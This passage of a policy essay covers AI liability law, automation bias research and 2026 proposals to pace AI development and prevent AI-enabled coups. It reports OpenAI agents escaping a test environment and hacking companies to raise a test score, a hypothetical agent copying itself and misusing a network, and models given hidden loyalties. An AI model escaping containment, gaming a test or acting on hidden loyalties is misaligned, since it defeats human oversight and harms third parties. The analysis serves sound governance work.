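Paying victims from company assets protects them only if the company has enough. An automated company might own only a few computers, or rent them. If it has $50,000 and causes $2 million of damage, its victims recover 2.5% of their losses. The Buenos Aires scientists warned that people too far removed from the consequences also have less reason to pay for supervision. Ricardo Nissen, a former head of the companies regulator, told a Senate hearing in August that the bill's main purpose was to free business owners from all responsibility,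 according to La Nación's *Senado*. That month Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's senators, promised changes that would make explicit that humans bear final responsibility.

The bill has not become law. It was on hold in the Senate by late September, according to Infobae's *El oficialismo hace cuentas en el Senado para destrabar el último lote* (2026), and the ordinary session ended on 30 November. Congress may debate only the 11 items on the government's list in December's extraordinary session, and this bill is not one of them, according to El Litoral's *Con Presupuesto y reforma electoral en la mira, el gobierno convocó a* (2026). The government has used a regulation to introduce other parts of the reform, such as simpler registration and companies with several unrelated lines of business.

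*How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, starts from a question the Argentine bill leaves open, how to tell whose AI did the damage. In their example, a user accepts an AI agent's offer to speed up their home internet. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because at least one of these AIs has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and none of the companies accepts the blame.

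Their remedy is the algorithmic corporation, a company that people own and AI systems run. A public register lists its owners. An AI can sign a contract or spend money for the corporation only by presenting the corporation's secure digital certificate. The owners give the certificate to a managing AI, which can pass on limited permissions to others. Whatever any of them does with this authority counts as the corporation's own act, so the corporation cannot avoid responsibility by blaming a rogue subordinate.

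| Legal form | People it requires | Who pays for damage |
|---|---|---|
| Automated company (Argentina) | An administrator who supervises | The company, from its own assets |
| Decentralised organisation (Argentina) | A legal representative and a promoter | The organisation, with the promoter fully liable for obligations at its founding |
| Algorithmic corporation | Owners on a public register | The corporation. Owners can lose their stake, and sometimes more |

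Owners could lose more than their stake where existing law allows it, for example if they set up the corporation with far too little money or were negligent themselves. Arbel and colleagues defend limited liability partly because it would encourage people to register their agents instead of deploying them anonymously.

They also hope that the corporation would give courts a way to deter AI directly. An AI needs money to pursue its goals, so the threat of a fine on the corporation gives it a reason to behave, whether or not it has feelings. The AI would also have a reason to keep the certificate away from AI systems with different goals, which might waste the corporation's assets. This is ingenious, but a fine deters only an AI that expects to need the money later. If an AI could get what it wanted through a single harmful act, the fine would take nothing it cared about. Even then, registered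 owners would be easier to sue than a swarm of anonymous AI systems.

### Signing and deciding

The Argentine bill relies on people to supervise automated companies, but a supervisor's signature shows only formal control. Real control also requires enough time and knowledge to recognise a bad recommendation, and a position secure enough to reject it. The Dutch officials who checked the model's choices lacked the knowledge, while many of the Australians had it but were not secure enough to act on it.

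Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested the knowledge part with 27 radiologists. Each assessed 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The radiologists chose the right category this often:

| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
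| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced group followed bad advice more than half the time. The experiment was small, and doctors may take more care when a real patient's health is at stake.

People do not always defer to AI, however. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the benefits affair. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), another study of radiologists, found that they gave too little weight to a system that was more accurate than most of them, and that access to it did not improve their average performance.

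Frequent overruling therefore does not prove that oversight is good. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the errors but also rejects 3% of the good recommendations ends up with about 54 wrong decisions, compared with 50 from approving everything. An organisation that wants to know whether its reviewers improve its decisions has to count both the errors they miss and the good recommendations they reject.

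*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is a problem for anyone who relies on human approval as a safeguard, because as AI improves, a reviewer's changes will more often be mistakes. A company that noticed this would have an honest reason to remove the reviewer, which is one way gradual disempowerment could proceed. But a reviewer who makes ordinary decisions slightly worse may still be worth having if she can refuse an illegal order, a benefit that average accuracy doesn't measure.

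The ability to judge may fade with disuse. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found a potentially precancerous growth in 28% of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22% after. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall.

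### Where AI has helped people decide

AI can also give people more of the knowledge that real control requires. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people to forecast outcomes such as exchange rates. Those who could consult a capable language model were about a quarter more accurate than a control group with a weaker one. A model the researchers had told to be overconfident also helped, so part of the benefit may have come from talking the question through.

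Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator on more than 5,000 people in Britain (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Members of small groups wrote their opinions on divisive questions, and the AI drafted a statement that it predicted the whole group would support. Members criticised the draft and the AI revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards. The human mediators were not professionals, and the statements had no practical consequences for participants. A parliament that used such a tool would also have to trust whoever trained it, because a mediator that drafts the statement can favour one side.

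The evidence on bargaining comes mostly from business. Walmart used an AI system to negotiate with suppliers too small to get much of its buyers' time. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek and colleagues, 2022) reports that the system reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers in a pilot and saved Walmart 1.5% on average. Some suppliers gained terms that nobody had had time to discuss before. But Walmart owned the system, and the benefits could be very uneven if only the larger party to a bargain has good AI.

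Some of the best evidence on public services comes from a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden, with more than 100,000 women. Two radiologists normally read every scan. In the AI group, the system sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Hernström and colleagues (2025) report that radiologists in this group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and no significant increase in false alarms. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Still, the trial's designers used AI to direct doctors' attention to the scans that needed it most, which is close to the opposite of what happened to officials under Robodebt.

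### Markets, bureaucracies and models

The political scientist Henry Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and their colleagues compare large AI models to markets and bureaucracies, which also process more information than any person could. They think it is a mistake to picture AI as an artificial official or manager. Markets, bureaucracies and models all work by simplifying. A price reduces everything that affects the supply of wheat to one number, a census puts people into categories, and a language model condenses an enormous amount of human writing. Each simplification leaves something out, and the omission usually benefits somebody.

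Their example is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Grain store owners learned to mix just enough good grain into poor grain for the whole lot to qualify for a higher grade, at the expense of the farmers who had sold it to them. Farmers knew they were losing money but found it hard to organise against what looked like a technical rule. Robodebt fits the same description, since it reduced 26 fortnights of income to one yearly figure, and welfare recipients lost money because of what that figure left out.

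On this view, AI will not simply give rulers a perfectly obedient civil service. Provincial officials in China have long distorted the economic statistics their superiors use to judge them. If the leadership asks a language model for reports instead, the same officials can feed the model flattering documents. Software also cannot remove the political part of an official's job. During the Second World War, American planners had to divide materials between the army and civilians, and they could not calculate how many tanks a refrigerator was worth.

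Arbel and colleagues start from nearly the opposite premise. They argue that agents already make countless choices nobody reviews, in pursuit of goals that differ somewhat from their users', and that the law should therefore treat them as actors. Each account fits some of the cases better than others. The Robodebt system had no goal of its own, and looking for one would only have distracted from the officials who kept it running. The AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's office did pursue a goal over several weeks, though badly, and describing it as a summary of human writing would not have helped anyone predict that it would sell its goods at a loss.

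## From 2026: attempts to slow AI and divide control over it

Australia took four years to stop Robodebt. If AI progress speeds up, governments may have to correct larger mistakes in far less time. They could try to slow AI down or arrange in advance that nobody controls too much of it. Early proposals were mostly about how to share AI's benefits and divide control of it.

### Settling some questions early

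In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that AI companies promise to share their profits widely if those profits became enormous, for example more than 1% of world output. That would now be over $1 trillion a year, while Anthropic and OpenAI both made operating losses in the third quarter of 2026. A company gives up very little by promising money it will probably never earn, so the best time to ask for the promise is early, while such profits still look unlikely. But a company that did earn that much might be powerful enough to break its promise.

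*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes dividing the means of producing AI as well as the money. MacAskill and Moorhouse want democracies to spread data centres and the most important parts of the chip industry among several countries, and to keep the best AI available to many users within each. A leader who seized power in one country would still need chips from the others. They also want people to start designing rules for property in space and for the rights of digital minds.

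MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that not all such questions can be left to AI that is wiser than people, because some problems will arrive before AI is good enough to solve them, and some solutions work only if people adopt them early. Agreements to share power are an example of such solutions. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of winning a race in which the winner gets everything. An equal split offers each of them the same result on average, without the risk of ending up with nothing, so both have a reason to sign. Once one country has a 90% chance of winning, an equal split would give it over 40% less than it could expect to get by racing.

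Decisions made in a hurry also tend to be worse. Robert Kennedy, who advised his brother during the Cuban missile crisis, later wrote that if the group had had to decide within 24 hours, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". That is a reason to settle some rules in advance. But people who make rules early know less about what they are regulating, and their mistakes could be locked in permanently. Early rules are therefore safest when later governments can amend them.

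### Safeguards against coups

Forethought's 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups recommends several barriers, so that a plotter who got past one would still face others. Developers would train their models to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and would write similar limits into government contracts. Models that do AI research would refuse to give other models hidden loyalties. Auditors would look for such loyalties by examining each model, its training data and its training code. Companies would also need security that even their senior executives could not bypass.

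Forethought wants governments to rule out using their AI for partisan purposes, buy military AI from more than one supplier, and prevent any one person from commanding enough of it to stage a coup. It also wants technical experts in both the executive and the legislature, and access to the strongest AI for several independent bodies. If a president declared an emergency on the basis of an AI's analysis of secret intelligence, legislators with equally good AI could test that analysis. Without it, they would have to accept or reject the analysis without being able to check it.

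A leader strong enough to attempt a coup might remove these safeguards first. Forethought accepts this, but argues that a leader could not remove some of them alone, and that safeguards would leave fewer easy opportunities for a coup. Even powerful people have a reason to support safeguards while they don't know who would end up in charge without them.

Two of these safeguards can conflict, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed. Buying from several suppliers protects a government from a hidden loyalty in one company's models, but it also weakens the limits any one company writes into its contract.

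### The July letter and Amodei's first plan

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI paused its model training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare.

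A week after the disclosure, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In the passage Zvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the signatories say that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone at once. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

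They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and their signatures did not commit their employers to anything. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as controlling when developers in a country or worldwide build AI above a specified level of ability.

The statement was more modest than an open letter from 2023, which called for an immediate pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Amodei and Altman did not sign that letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little, because the models were too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study. He compared studying those models to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

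By the time he published this essay in September 2026, two things had convinced him that AI companies should slow down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults as OpenAI's could take over the entire internet.

Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading AI company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democracies then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that every part of the plan that would slow AI depended on others.

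The evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers. They would test a company's finished models, and also check how it trains them and whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the evaluators' reports, but Amodei promised not to remove findings just because they were unfavourable. This access matters for pacing because a company can make large gains through better software, which nobody could detect by counting its chips.

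Altman promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also backed the essay, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. But METR's study of Anthropic omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies still do not give evaluators as much access as employees have, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

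### Could rivals legally agree to slow down?

In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) posted in early September, the signatories urged AI companies to negotiate a common pacing framework that third parties could verify. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

Such a negotiation might break American competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell, so Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver. On 18 September, six days after his essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

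Companies may legally reach the same decision independently, so the subscribers will probably need to show more than executives endorsing one another's views. But the lawsuit could discourage the detailed talks that pacing requires, such as those about when each company will train its next model. A broad waiver would be risky because a cartel would want to share the same details. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that imposed the same delay on every company would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making an agreement among themselves.

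### The White House Accord

On 29 September the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each also agreed to bring in an outside auditor and to make an independent board committee responsible for making sure problems are fixed.

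President Trump called the one-page agreement "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), though it has no legal force. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). No Chinese developer is a party to the agreement.

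The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the signatories agreed to those listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring basic company rules for these controls into force |
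| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

The accord sets no date by which auditors must finish, so a company can meet the December deadline for auditors by signing a contract. It also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, so two companies could pass very different tests. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of later laws. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety.

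The accord doesn't require anyone to slow down. The board committees could divide control within a company only if the board can overrule the chief executive. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he could replace directors who opposed him.

### Paris and the United Nations

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could still be useful, because a developer that learns how a rival's agents escaped can check its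 own systems for the same fault, even without an agreement on how fast to develop AI.

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The request is not binding, and governments would still have to decide what the overseers could inspect. Even if governments met his deadline, they would finish the framework in late 2027. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November, the AI Futures Project judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

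### A compulsory wait

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlined a possible American law that would require AI companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and let evaluators in. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a company that trained a model that advanced the frontier would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, and a government agency could extend the wait.

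The effect of a fixed wait depends on how fast AI is progressing. If a company builds its models one after another and each must wait 90 days before helping with the next:

| Time to build the next model | Time including the wait | Pace compared with no wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 455 days | 80% |
| 90 days | 180 days | 50% |
| 10 days | 100 days | 10% |

The rule would therefore slow development only slightly if progress stayed slow, but greatly if progress became very fast. The real slowdown would be smaller, because people and older models could work on the next model during the wait. But a company also gains more by cheating as progress gets faster. Skipping the wait makes it 1.25 times as fast as its rivals in the first row and ten times as fast in the last.

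Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the rule, with an exemption for safety research. The exemption is sensible but could be hard to police, since work that makes a model more reliable often makes it more useful too. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to at least January, to improve security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). This partly answers Infobae's criticism, because the company has now slowed some of its work on its own.

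Six weeks is long compared with the leads that AI developers hold over one another. Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. In August, AI Futures Project estimated the gap with China at about seven months. Three 90-day waits would total about nine months, enough to erase a seven-month lead if Chinese developers kept their current pace. But they might slow down too, because some may learn from American models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Amodei wants the United States to crack down on large-scale distillation and keep restricting chip exports, so that American companies can wait without losing their lead.

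### Why slowing AI can concentrate control

Pacing is easier when only a few companies can build advanced AI. A secret attempt to seize power, however, is easier to expose when there are many. In the following example, each developer has a 90% chance of keeping to an agreed delay and a 50% chance of noticing and exposing a plot by a rival:

| Number of developers | Chance that all keep to the delay | Chance that a rival exposes a plot |
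|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0% |
| 3 | 73% | 75% |
| 6 | 53% | 97% |
| 20 | 12% | Over 99.9% |

These probabilities are invented, and real ones would not be independent, because a company that broke the agreement would give the others a reason to break it too. But the example shows why verification is important. If inspectors raised each developer's chance of complying to 99%, the chance that all of them complied would be 94% with six developers and 82% with twenty. A country with good inspectors could keep several developers and still slow them down.

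A slowdown might even spread power, because if only the most advanced models have to wait, companies that are behind get time to catch up. The greater danger is the power to enforce the rule. An agency that extended one company's wait by 90 days but not its rival's could decide which of them led the industry, and a president who controlled the agency could use it to reward loyalty. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. This objection is strong against giving one agency wide discretion, but weaker against a fixed wait for everyone, including the government's own projects, with quick appeals to a court.

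David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry shapes its regulation for its own benefit. Compulsory tests and audits could fit, because a large company can pay for them more easily than a new one. The wait fits less well, because it applies to models that advance the frontier and would mostly hold back leaders such as Anthropic. Amodei also supports two things that a company trying only to protect itself would probably oppose. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies that obey the rules to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

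Without such a law, companies would keep setting the pace themselves. Sharma and Monalisa argue that this also lets very few people make a decision of great public importance. Citizens can vote out a government, but they cannot see how AI companies make their most important decisions and have little influence over them.

### One central project

A government could merge all advanced AI development into a single project. With no domestic rival to race against, the project could stop for months whenever its staff found a fault. It would also have fewer places to guard. A thief who copied a model could undo a delay by developing the model further elsewhere, and in August the AI Futures Project judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against AI agents.

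But whoever ran the project would have exclusive use of the strongest AI, which would greatly increase the risk of a coup. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks, and to build in safeguards if they do centralise.

The case for a single project is strongest if progress is fast, because competing companies might have no time to be careful. But the government would then have only months to arrange independent oversight, and a hurried merger would probably start the project before the safeguards were ready. If progress is slow, companies can take more care without merging, so by merging them the government would create a dangerous monopoly for little benefit.

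### An agreement between governments

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a longer delay, which its team calls Plan A. It is a recommendation, whereas *AI 2027* was a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers do not think people can prevent superintelligence, only slow it down until the world is ready.

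Ten more years would leave time for elections, court cases and alignment research, but would also delay some of AI's benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI can speed up medicine as much as Amodei expects, a long delay would mean more deaths like that. The two governments would need strong powers over anyone who tried to build advanced AI without permission, and they might not give those powers up in 2040.

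Plan A would gain the most time if progress is fast, but that is also when it would be hardest to arrange. In its scenario, governments have until 2030, but the AI Futures Project's November update suggests they may have less time. If progress is slow, governments would have time to negotiate, but the plan would gain less time. Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is already 2040, so if he is right, a ban until then might change little apart from who held the power to enforce it.

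### Several supervised companies

Amodei's proposed law would leave several companies competing and put evaluators inside all of them. Rivals could look for hidden loyalties in one another's models, evaluators could compare safety practices, and courts and state governments would provide checks that no federal agency controlled. This depends on no company getting far ahead of the others.

If progress is fast, evaluators who already work inside a company could report a problem within days, while the courts in the Pentagon dispute took months. But the leading company might move so far ahead that neither its rivals nor its evaluators could understand its models. The compulsory wait is meant to prevent this, so it would have to take effect before the acceleration began.

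If progress is slow, rivals have time to catch up, and regulators can correct rules that don't work. Regulatory capture then becomes the greater risk, because regulators who spend years relying on the companies for information, and perhaps for their next jobs, may adopt the companies' point of view. Publishing audits and rotating the auditors would help, but the companies would still know more about the technology than the regulators do.

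### Wide release

Mark Zuckerberg argued in *The Wall Street Journal* in July 2026 that everyone should have superintelligence. According to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Concentrating AI Power in a Few Companies Is ‘Dangerous’*, he thought it was dangerous to believe that safety required an "extreme concentration of power". He also expected widely available AI to create jobs by making it cheaper to start a business.

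The most thorough way to spread AI is to publish a model's weights. No company could then cut off a critic or a foreign hospital that ran its own copy, and independent researchers could search the model for hidden loyalties. But no government could impose a waiting period on a file that people around the world had already downloaded, and users could remove the model's safeguards. Amodei has warned that criminals could use such models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Anthropic did not sign a July letter in favour of open models, though Willison quotes its statement that it has "never advocated for a ban" on them.

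Publishing a model's weights also does not give people the chips needed to run it. A company with 1,000 times as many chips as a university can run 1,000 times as many copies of the same model. If progress is fast, developers could use unreleased models to pull far ahead of anything they had published. Wide release would then give dangerous abilities to many people while leaving a few companies with most of the power. If progress is slow, the case for wide release is much better, because open models stay close to the best ones and people have time to strengthen their defences.

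A developer can also share access to a model without publishing its weights. It could keep a new model on its own computers during the compulsory wait and let legislators' experts, courts, rival companies and allied governments test it there. This would slow the model's use in AI research while letting people outside the company learn what it can do. Each additional tester would make leaks and theft more likely, so the developer would have to improve its security before it could safely add more.
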